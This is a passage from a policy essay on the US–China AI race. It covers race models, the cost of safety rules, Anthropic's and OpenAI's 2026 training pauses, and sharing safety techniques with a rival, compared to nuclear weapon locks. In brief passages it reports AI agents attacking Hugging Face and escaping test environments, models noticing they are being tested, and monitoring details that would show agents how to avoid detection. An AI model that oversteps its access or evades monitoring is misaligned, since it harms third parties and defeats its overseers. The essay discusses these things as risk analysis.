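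*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the race over time. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and the one that starts behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the strongest version it can build. Using the strongest version makes a state more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk. For both states, disaster is always worse than losing.

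Whether the laggard uses the technology before it knows how to do so safely depends on enmity and on how capable it is. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's version would hardly work, it waits, and catching up raises the risk. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it uses the technology anyway, because it has little hope of winning otherwise. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the laggard can achieve the same results with a version it understands better. A leader that expects the laggard to act unsafely may take more risk itself to end the race first.

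China is arguably this kind of capable laggard, since it is only months behind. If Stafford and colleagues are right, widening a modest American lead could make Chinese developers more willing to take risks, unless the lead became so wide that they gave up. This goes against the formula above, in which a higher chance of being first is good for the United States whenever b is higher than a.

They also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example with low enmity, both states always use the strongest version of the technology they have when its risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits, and above 20% the leader waits too. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore tempt both states to stop waiting. This effect matters less at high enmity, because states already use risky versions.

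This working paper describes knowledge in only three steps, so we can't use it to judge whether a seven-month gap is dangerous or discouraging. It also assumes a fixed rate of progress, so no state can speed up by spending more. The race often has several possible equilibria, and Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk, so a real race could turn out worse.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, so the state with the better performance is more likely to win but may lose. Its chance of winning depends on its lead and on the "decisiveness" of the race, m. A state whose performance is better by 0.1 has a 62% chance of winning when m is 5 and an 88% chance when m is 20. When a small lead nearly settles the result, states have more reason to skimp on safety,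 and the paper finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

Decisiveness also determines whether the race is safer when each state knows how far along its rival is. Two states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. In a race that isn't very decisive, the first effect is stronger, so it is safer for each to know the other's capability than to know only its own. In a very decisive race, the second effect is stronger, and knowing the other's capability makes the race more dangerous. In the plotted example, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about m = 6.

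They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted about how many missiles his factories made. He hoped the Americans would give up, but they couldn't check his claims, believed they were behind, and built as fast as they could. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

The historical evidence is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues give one case for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private knowledge, and the cases fit these categories loosely. The missile race was mostly about how many missiles each side had, and their example of a dangerous race between close rivals is the launch of the first satellites, which posed no risk of global disaster. They also acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure.

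The US government knows a good deal about what Chinese developers can do, because its testers can download most of their models. Chinese developers know less about American models that companies haven't released. AI that speeds up AI research may make the race more decisive, because a small lead could grow by itself. If so, the most dangerous case in the model is a close race in which each side knows the other's capabilities.

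Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster too. Each state then takes fewer precautions because, as discussed above, a careless rival reduces the benefit of a state's own care. A government may understand that most of the benefit remains and still be tempted to do less.

### What the rules cost

None of these models shows how much safety costs. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate this in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He looked at the main American proposals of the time, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which cover tests for catastrophic abilities and protection for whistleblowers.

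Alexander started from two non-profits that already run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, whose budgets he put at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. Later requirements, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

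Alexander assumed that America has ten times as much computing power as China. If safety rules make each training run 2% more expensive, American developers can train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times. He thought a tenfold advantage amounted to a lead of one to two years, so by his figures the rules would shorten that lead by three to six days.

The obvious objection is that safety work slows a developer more by taking up time and staff than by using computing power. If a test holds a model back for a month, the developer loses that month however many chips it owns. The only basis for saying the 1% figure covers delay is the opinion of some unnamed employees. The staff used for safety are also hard to count, because the people who could test a model for dangerous behaviour are often the people who could improve it.

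Anthropic has made the same point about itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about the company, quotes a warning in its stock-market prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how large the effect is. The post also reports that Amodei said Anthropic had held its model Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That loss is far larger than 1%.

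Alexander considers the possibility that his estimate is wrong by a factor of ten and that ten more such rules follow. Ten rules that each added 10% would double the cost of training and cut America's advantage from ten times to five. By his conversion, America would lose four to seven months, which is most of its lead, so his conclusion depends on the rules staying roughly as light as they were.

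His tenfold figure is a little high for chips already installed, since Epoch AI's count works out at about seven to one. The difference hardly affects the burden of the rules, because 2% is an equally small share of either figure. But The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that some Chinese developers also use American chips in foreign data centres, and a count by location misses those.

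Export policy can change the ratio much more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China with no smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips. By his conversion, a fall from ten to two would shorten the American lead by between eight and 17 months.

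Later figures support him on this. The Council on Foreign Relations analyzed a sale of three million H200 chips, which would have cut the American advantage in installed chips from seven to one to about three to one, not counting the chips America added that year. China can't easily replace such chips itself, because Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia.

The weaker part of Alexander's calculation is the assumption that a tenfold advantage in computing power should give a lead of one to two years. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months, and by less on some measures. If America's whole advantage gives it only seven months, a 2% rise in training costs would shorten the lead by less than two days, so the rules seem to slow America even less than he calculated. But because the lead is shorter than he thought, any rule that adds calendar time uses up a larger share of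 it.

Some safety measures protect the lead. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they secure their unreleased weights against theft. Chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Alexander adds that an early accident could provoke a panic and much heavier rules. For measures like these, σ may be negative, meaning that safety work would make American developers more likely to be first.

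### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 give some evidence of what real delays look like. The company paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it paused work on its most capable models again, and said it would resume only once it had better safeguards.

Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Anthropic had put off training its next model. According to Tech Trenches, the company delayed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

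Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date or could confirm the delay, and that the company's products kept coming out on schedule. This is a fair criticism of the pause as evidence of Anthropic's restraint. It also makes the pause weak evidence of how far real restraint would set a developer back.

The effect of a delay depends on what it interrupts. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's modelling of Anthropic's measures. Putting off a training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is probably short because research continues in the meantime and goes into the later run. The 14-day wait has a larger effect. If it applied to every new model, AI would become able to do all AI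 research about two weeks later and nearly all office work about four weeks later.

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay those milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. Each wait delays more than a training run, because AI increasingly does the research that produces better AI, so everything that follows is delayed too. Lifland stresses that these numbers are very uncertain.

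To compare such delays with the break-even formula, we can convert months of lead into a chance of being first, using the formula for the chance of winning from Emery-Xu and colleagues. Suppose that American developers have an 80% chance of being first with a seven-month lead and a 50% chance with no lead, and that every month of lead counts the same. Suppose also that the safety work halves home risk from 10% to 5%.

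| Months of lead spent | Chance that American developers are first | Total risk if b = 20% | Total risk if b = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no safety work | 80% | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| None | 80% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 73% | 9.1% | 17.2% |
| 3.5 | 67% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 60% | 11.0% | 23.1% |
| 7 | 50% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| 12 | 27% | 15.9% | 37.8% |

If the rival risk is 20%, the United States could spend a little over six months of its seven-month lead on safety and still be better off. If the rival risk is 50%, it could spend about two and a half months. If the rival risk is 20% and a rival victory is a quarter as bad as a catastrophe, it could spend about three months.

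A compulsory wait that shortened the lead by two months would pass all three tests, while one that shortened it by three and a half to five months would pass only the first. But this assumes that waiting halves home risk, and nobody knows whether it would. If waiting cut home risk by only one percentage point, from 10% to 9%, it would be justified only if it lowered the chance of being first by no more than about 7 points, which is roughly two months of lead.

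A pause at one company shrinks the national lead much less than a pause at every American company. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI doesn't, the best American system may arrive no later than it would have, and Anthropic loses ground mostly to its American competitors. The safety benefit is also smaller, because the other companies keep taking the same risks. A law that binds every American developer reduces domestic risk more but also gives up more of the national lead.

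### Buying a year with a seven-month lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that companies slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He argued that slowing down would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, but that researchers can now learn a great deal from existing models. He thought an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment, meaning how well a system's goals match what its developers intend.

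He wanted the companies to admit outside evaluators, then developers in democratic countries to adopt common limits, and then an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought this coordinated pacing was possible without sacrificing America's lead.

If the United States slowed down alone for a year, it would fall behind, and its chance of being first would drop to 27% in the table. Even if the extra year made American systems perfectly safe, the total risk would be 73% × 20%, or 14.6%, compared with 12% without any slowdown. Two years would be worse. This holds even if the rival isn't especially reckless, as long as it is twice as dangerous and keeps going at full speed.

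According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants tighter restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against theft and distillation. These measures could lengthen the lead and so allow a longer slowdown. It is doubtful that they could extend the lead from seven months to two years, since Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of American ones since 2023 despite the controls.

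Lifland disagrees with him about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

President Trump has rejected slowing down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". In the formula's terms, he considers a rival victory so harmful that σ matters more than Δ. But even someone who agrees with him should support safety measures that cause little delay, which include most of the rules Alexander examined.

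A lead helps safety because the leader can stop and test a system before anyone else has one like it. American developers with a seven-month lead could spend three months checking whether a new system tries to deceive them and fixing what they find, and still be four months ahead. But if learning to control the system takes a year, spending all seven months on it may leave the system nearly as dangerous as before, and the lead will be gone.

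A thin lead is also hard to use because nobody knows exactly how long it is. Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 run from about four months to eight. If a government used five months of its lead for safety work, it would still be three months ahead by the longest estimate but one month behind by the shortest. It would have to keep a margin for error, which could take up most of such a short lead.

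## Can safety techniques be passed to a rival?

One country's safety work can also make a rival's AI safer if the rival's developers learn to use it. Even a government that cares only about its own citizens gains from this, because a catastrophe caused by the rival would kill them too. Some methods are easy to pass on, since an engineer in Hangzhou can read how a Californian company trains its models and try the same thing. Others depend on unwritten experience, and some would also help the rival build more capable systems.

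### What a transfer is worth

Spillover, written ε, is how many percentage points rival risk falls for each point that safety work cuts from home risk. It could be above zero because the rival adopts a technique, or because it follows an example without receiving any technique.

Suppose again that home risk (a) is 10%, rival risk (b) is 20% and failures are independent, so the total risk is 28%. If safety work cuts home risk by 5 points and leaves rival risk unchanged, the total falls to 24%. If ε is 0.4, rival risk also falls by 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, to 18%. After subtracting the 0.9% overlap, the total is 5% + 18% − 0.9% = 22.1%. The safety work then reduces total risk by 5.9 points instead of 4.

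In general, if Δ is the cut in home risk and a′ is the home risk that remains,

fall in total risk = Δ(1 − b) + εΔ(1 − a′)

The first term is the benefit of safer home systems, and the second is the benefit of safer rival systems. The table applies this formula to a 5-point cut at home and also gives the totals for nested failures.

| Spillover (ε) | Rival risk afterwards | Total risk if failures are independent (28% before) | Total risk if failures are nested (20% before) |
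|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 22% | 25.9% | 22% |
| 0 | 20% | 24% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 22.1% | 18% |
| 1 | 15% | 19.3% | 15% |

If failures are nested, safety work at home achieves nothing here unless some of it reaches the rival. People who believe that American and Chinese systems would fail in the same cases therefore have the strongest reason to share techniques. They also have more reason to expect sharing to work, because two sides that face the same technical problem can probably use the same solution.

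Spillover is negative if publishing a technique makes the rival more dangerous, for example by speeding up its AI development. If failures are independent, safety work at home would still reduce total risk unless ε fell below about −0.84. If failures are nested, any negative spillover raises total risk.

A spillover of ε = 0.4 is modest in this example, because the rival has to cut its risk by only a tenth, from 20% to 18%. Home developers have halved their risk. If the rival used the same methods equally well, it might halve its own risk to 10%, which would make ε equal to 2.

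But the United States may be the larger source of risk. With the earlier figures of 6.8% for home risk and 3.4% for rival risk, halving home risk removes 3.4 points, while cutting Chinese risk by a tenth removes 0.34, so ε is 0.1. Washington gains less from sharing a technique when its rival is the smaller source of risk. Beijing would gain more from passing a good technique to American companies.

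### Locks for nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best-studied precedent. A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps anyone from arming it without a code held by higher authorities. Around 1960, American officials worried that a rogue officer or a thief might get hold of weapons stationed in Europe, often on allied bases. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for those weapons.

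A lock on a Soviet weapon would also have protected Americans, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war. But the United States shared this kind of technology with some countries and withheld it from others. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) explains the difference by comparing four cases.

| Country | Years | What the United States did | Technology | Trust between engineers |
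|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Shared it | Simple | Little, but little needed |
| China | 1990–99 | Withheld it | Complex | Too little |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Withheld it | Complex | Too little |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Shared it | Complex | Built up over years of joint work |

The Soviet case was easy because an engineer who learned that a weapon could have a coded lock, and roughly how one worked, could design his own. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive facts about the weapons. The Soviet Union later had its own locks, though it is hard to tell how much the American description contributed.

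Later locks were much harder to explain. Designers put them deep inside the weapon so that a thief couldn't bypass them, and made some disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Someone who helps another country fit such a lock has to discuss how that country's weapons work, and may reveal how his own country's weapons work.

Engineers also need tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn by doing a job and can't fully write down. They pick it up by working beside someone who has it, and Ding argues that this takes trust between the two sides' engineers. American and Russian weapons laboratories built that trust after the Soviet Union collapsed, when their scientists worked together for years on storing warheads safely and guarding them.

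American and Chinese weapons scientists also worked together on protecting nuclear material from 1994 to 1999, but the United States did not hand over the locks. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges stopped.

Ding's explanation fits all four cases, but other explanations fit some of them too. Russia in the 1990s was poor, short of guards and no longer an active enemy, so Washington had less to fear from helping it. Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and is not one of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, so American lawyers could argue that helping with its weapons would breach the treaty. That argument doesn't apply to China, which is one of the five. The Chinese case is therefore better evidence that complexity and distrust can block a transfer, and it is the case closest to AI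 today.

Help with safety can also backfire. A government that trusts the locks on its nuclear weapons may hand the weapons to more field commanders or keep them ready to fire. Pakistan reportedly stored its warheads apart from its missiles, and reliable locks might have made its generals more willing to put them together. Similarly, if a borrowed technique makes each Chinese AI system 10% less likely to cause a catastrophe, and Chinese companies respond by using 11% more of them in dangerous settings, the benefit is gone. In the race model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, making the technology safer can also lead states to deploy it sooner.

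Explaining a safeguard can also show a rival how to defeat it. If a company describes exactly how it monitors its agents, a hostile state learns what those agents would have to do to avoid detection.

The recipient may also refuse the help. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that American locks for their nuclear weapons would contain a hidden switch that let the United States disable them. Chinese developers could have the same worry about American monitoring software, and American developers about Chinese software. Sharing a description of a technique raises this worry much less, because the recipient builds its own version.

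### Which AI techniques are like the early locks

AI developers can share more of their safety techniques by describing them than weapons engineers could, because AI methods are mostly mathematics and code. Chinese companies also employ people who can apply published methods. The table gives some examples, with a judgement on each.

| What one side could share | Can the other side use it from a description? | Main danger in sharing it |
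|---|---|---|
| A report of how an agent escaped its test environment | Yes | It shows others a method that worked |
| A method for training models to follow instructions | Mostly | It makes models more useful, so it may speed up the rival |
| Tests for help with biological weapons | Only in part | The questions may reveal what weapons experts know |
| The daily practice of isolating and watching agents | Only in part | It reveals the company's own security |

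An incident report is probably closest to the early locks. OpenAI and METR both published reports on the July attack on Hugging Face. A Chinese developer could use them, without OpenAI's code, to check whether its own agents can reach the internet during tests and whether anyone would notice if they did.

Containment is less like the early locks because it depends on what staff do every day. They have to set up hundreds of test environments correctly, read the logs and stop a run when something looks wrong. Anthropic's staff knew that test environments should be isolated and still misconfigured some. A Chinese company could make the same mistake after reading a good manual. Engineers from both sides could probably teach each other more by working together, as the American and Russian weapons scientists did.

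### What Chinese developers have adopted

Chinese developers already use safety methods that American companies published. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most widespread. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, and OpenAI later used the method to make its chatbots helpful and less likely to say harmful things. Alibaba described using RLHF in its first report on the Qwen models, in 2023.

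In December 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against a list of written principles so that people need to rate fewer of them. Two years later, DeepSeek described using it in the technical report on its V3 model.

These cases show that a published method can reach a rival within a year or two without an agreement between governments. They are weaker evidence that the method makes the rival's models safer. DeepSeek reported that constitutional AI had improved its model's scores in tests where judges rate the answers, which is a commercial benefit. Although DeepSeek had learned the method, its models were still far easier to jailbreak than American ones when the US government tested them in 2025.

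A company's business model can stop it from using a safety technique it understands. In early 2025, Anthropic published a method in which separate models screen what users ask and what the chatbot answers. Anthropic can run these filters because its models stay on its own servers. A Chinese company that publishes its models' weights can describe the same filters to its users, but anyone who wants to make a pathogen will run the model without them.

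RLHF spread quickly partly because it makes models more useful. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique with "capability externalities", meaning that it also improves a system's performance. The techniques a rival most readily adopts may therefore be the ones a leader has most reason to withhold. A leader can safely share a technique that only costs money and slows a product down, but a rival has less reason to use it.

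Some researchers have kept work private for this reason. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies how to control advanced AI, announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default because it feared that some results would help people build powerful AI sooner. Companies have less reason to announce such decisions, and a company that keeps a technique secret may be doing so because of its American competitors rather than China.

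Suppose that all the risk comes from whoever builds the first decisive system, and that American developers have an 80% chance of being first. If safety work has already cut the risk from an American system to 5%, and the risk from a rival's system is 20%, the total risk is 8%. A spillover of 0.4 lowers the rival's risk to 18% and the total to 7.6%. On this rough calculation, withholding safety techniques makes sense only if sharing them would add more than 0.4 percentage points of risk in other ways.

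But each percentage point the United States loses from its chance of being first now adds 0.13 points of risk, since 18% minus 5% is 13%. A loss of about three points cancels the benefit of sharing. That is a little under one month of lead, by the conversion used earlier for the pauses of 2026. Under these assumptions, publishing a technique that brought China two months closer would do more harm than good, even if it made Chinese systems safer.

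If no system is decisive, the same spillover is worth much more, at 1.9 points. The case for withholding a technique is therefore strongest for people who think that one system will be decisive and that the technique gives away a lot of capability. It is weak for accident reports, which contain little that would help a rival build a better model.

### What rivals can share with little danger

Bucknall and colleagues looked at which areas of AI safety research the United States and China could work on together. They assessed four areas of research for four dangers. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help one side more than the other, reveal secrets about other technology such as weapons, or give one side a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

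| Area | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used, or what data it trained a model on | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | Safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident, standards for guarding weights | Governments may push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing power and research software | The rival can use it to build more capable systems |
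| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | Tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers draw on military secrets |

They judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation, though they don't advise against the other two.

Verification is easier because a good method can confirm a claim without revealing much else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply one of its own. Similarly, inspectors could confirm how much computing power a company used for a training run without seeing the model.

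A dishonest partner might help design a verification tool with a flaw that lets it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find faults in them.

Sharing protocols carries little danger because they mostly record what both sides already know. For the same reason, it may do little to lower rival risk. If Chinese developers learn nothing new from a shared framework, ε can rise above zero only if they start doing things they already knew about but weren't doing. Z.ai's unkept promise to publish a safety framework suggests that agreement on paper is not enough to make them start.

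Bucknall and colleagues measured only the dangers of cooperation and left its benefits for others to study, so a government can use their ranking to find low-risk areas for cooperation. Joint evaluations might be more valuable even though they are riskier, because tacit knowledge matters in testing. Researchers who have spent months getting a model to show its dangerous abilities can teach others things that aren't in a test's published questions.

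American and Chinese scientists already work together. American researchers write more papers with Chinese colleagues than with those of any other country, and since 2017 this has been true of AI safety research as well, though most American AI safety papers have no foreign author. Useful ideas have also spread from China to other countries. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks, and developers around the world adopted them.

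### Trading knowledge for restraint

So far the leader has given techniques away and hoped the rival uses them, but it could instead trade knowledge for a promise. *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), analyses a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares its discoveries in others.

Their model is a race between two players whose knowledge grows over time, partly by luck. New technologies bring benefits as they arrive, but some turn out to harm both players. Whoever first reaches "transformative" AI gets a large reward, and the other player suffers a loss. In every period, each player can do research and share what it knows.

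Stafford and Trager explain why the leader can't pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to catch up, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

Shared knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close behind. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can start racing again and still have a real chance of winning. This gives the leader a reason to keep its word for as long as the pact lasts.

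Stafford and Trager find that when being first matters a great deal and ordinary advances are also valuable, two players can make a pact to avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

Suppose each player values winning the race at 100 and losing at 0. Ordinary products fund the laggard's research, so it has no reason to drop out without a deal. The leader could offer knowledge worth 20 to the laggard in exchange for dropping out. Sharing it would leave the leader 10 worse off. If the laggard has a 30% chance of winning, racing is worth 30 to it, so it would refuse. If it has a 5% chance, it would accept, but the leader would give up 10 to avoid an expected loss of only 5. A deal is possible when the laggard's chance is between 10% and 20%.

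This example leaves out accidents. Including them would widen the range, because a danger to both sides gives each side another reason to make a deal.

Stafford and Trager extend the model to cases where one player can't fully see what the other is doing, and find that some pacts still hold. They point out that a leader who hides a discovery from the laggard usually can't sell products based on it, because selling them would reveal it. But the leader can still hide a discovery it uses only for its own research, which is a serious exception if AI companies increasingly use their best systems to build better ones.

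The model does not include spending on safety, but Stafford and Trager expect a pact to improve safety too. A leader with nobody chasing it has less reason to cut corners. The laggard receives technology that the leader has already tested, so it can avoid repeating the leader's mistakes.

Stafford and Trager draw a parallel with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and get help with civilian nuclear power. Kennedy expected many more countries to have the bomb within a decade. About 40 could build one, according to a 2005 source they cite, and nine have done so. They think civilian help mattered in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to join, though they acknowledge that American protection of allies also limited the number of nuclear-armed countries. Some critics of the treaty believe civilian help spread the knowledge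 needed for weapons.

A pact over AI would be harder to agree on than the treaty was. Reactors and bombs are separate objects, and inspectors can check what happens to the fuel. But a general AI model that writes good software may also be good at breaking into computers, so the leading country would struggle to share only the harmless abilities, and the lagging country would struggle to give up only the dangerous ones. China would also have to accept being second in the technology its government most wants to lead.

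American bargaining power is also smaller than the model assumes. Chinese companies already read American research and, according to Anthropic and American security agencies, copy American models through distillation, so they would give up little for knowledge they can get anyway. Washington could offer chips instead, but like money and unlike knowledge, chips can be withheld once the leader no longer needs the deal. Unlike money, chips already delivered would keep helping the laggard to race.

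The United States is also moving away from such an exchange. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

### The "super intelligence" dialogue

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks and have announced an exchange of testing practices. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House published a list of what the two presidents had agreed. It included a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about serious AI incidents. They were to hold the next exchange by November.

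Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that American officials had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. That might cover a Chinese agent that broke into an American power company, but perhaps not one that escaped its test environment and did no damage. Developers would learn more from the escape, because they could still prevent a break-in.

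The White House also set a limit on the talks, which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said must not "drift toward global governance". A ban on binding rules would still leave room for sharing techniques, which McNaughton did without a treaty when he described the locks.

The most relevant promise came on 10 November, when Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also mentioned practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. Bucknall and colleagues would probably class such an exchange as work on protocols, since each side can describe how it tests without testing the other's models, so it would be fairly safe for both sides.

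The value of sharing safety techniques would depend on how detailed the advice was. If American officials told their Chinese counterparts that companies should test models before releasing them, they would add nothing to what Chinese researchers already write. They could usefully explain how to tell when a model has noticed that it is being tested, since developers in both countries face this problem. To do so, testers would have to describe failures as well as successes, and it isn't clear that either government would let them.

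Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency as reporting that Xi asked for joint work to prevent AI security risks and to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

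The most specific result was the understanding that people must take part in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how this would work. Each side made a promise about its own conduct, and neither gave the other a technique. A technical version would be more like the locks, with each side describing how it prevents a machine from launching a weapon without a person's code.

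Both governments still see the talks as a supplement to the AI race. Bessent said after the meeting that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On 20 November Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards, and repeated that whoever wins in AI wins. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

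These aims are compatible as long as the two sides share techniques that make systems safer without making them much more capable. Accident reports fit that description well, and the incident channel is the obvious place to share them, but it was still not working in mid-November. The two presidents will next have a chance to settle how it will work in December, when they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

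Each government would also need to know about an incident at home before it could warn the other. Beijing may already receive this information through China's reporting rules. Under California's law, incident reports go to a state office, so Washington may have to rely on what OpenAI or Anthropic chooses to tell it.

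## Does restraint at home change what the rival does?

A country can also influence its rival by example, without sharing techniques. If Washington made American companies take more care or slow down, Chinese officials might copy the restraint, ignore it, relax because AI seemed less dangerous, or speed up to take advantage. The evidence so far suggests that they mostly ignore American rules and react to what American AI systems can do. That evidence is thin because the United States has never imposed strict national rules on AI.

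### Four possible responses

The earlier rough figures for the United States were 6.8% for home risk and 3.4% for rival risk. The table shows the total risk to Americans if new American rules halve home risk, for each possible Chinese response. The sizes of the responses are invented.

| China's response | Rival risk afterwards | Spillover (ε) | Total risk if failures are independent (10.0% before) | Total risk if failures are nested (6.8% before) |
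|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies: halves its own risk too | 1.7% | 0.5 | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Ignores | 3.4% | 0 | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| Relaxes: risk rises by a tenth | 3.7% | −0.1 | 7.0% | 3.7% |
| Speeds up: risk rises by half | 5.1% | −0.5 | 8.3% | 5.1% |

In this example, the rules make Americans safer whatever China does. The risk from Chinese developers would have to double to 6.8% to cancel the benefit, whether failures are independent or nested. But if failures are nested and China is the larger source of risk, any response that raises Chinese risk leaves Americans worse off. The table doesn't include the harm from losing the lead, which matters if one system will be decisive.

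Chinese officials might copy American restraint because it would show that the US government believes its own warnings about AI. Accepting slower growth for American companies is stronger evidence of that belief than a speech. Chinese developers might also feel less pressure to cut corners if they were less afraid of falling behind.

American restraint also gives China a small direct incentive to be careful, because a country's own care is less valuable when its rival is careless. If failures are independent, each point cut from Chinese risk lowers the total risk to Chinese citizens by 0.932 points when American risk is 6.8%, and by 0.966 points when it is 3.4%. That increase of under 4% is too small to change anybody's policy.

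Less obviously, the rival might respond by relaxing its own precautions. People judge how dangerous a technology is partly from accidents and alarming demonstrations. If American companies were careful enough to prevent these, Chinese officials might conclude that researchers had exaggerated the danger and spend less on safety.

A rival government that mainly wants to win might speed up if it saw a chance to overtake, but its developers would not necessarily become more reckless. In the race model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is catching up may take more risks or fewer, depending on how much it minds losing.

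### Biological weapons and spray cans

In November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, without waiting for any other country to do the same. The United States lost little by this, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and its generals didn't much value germ weapons.

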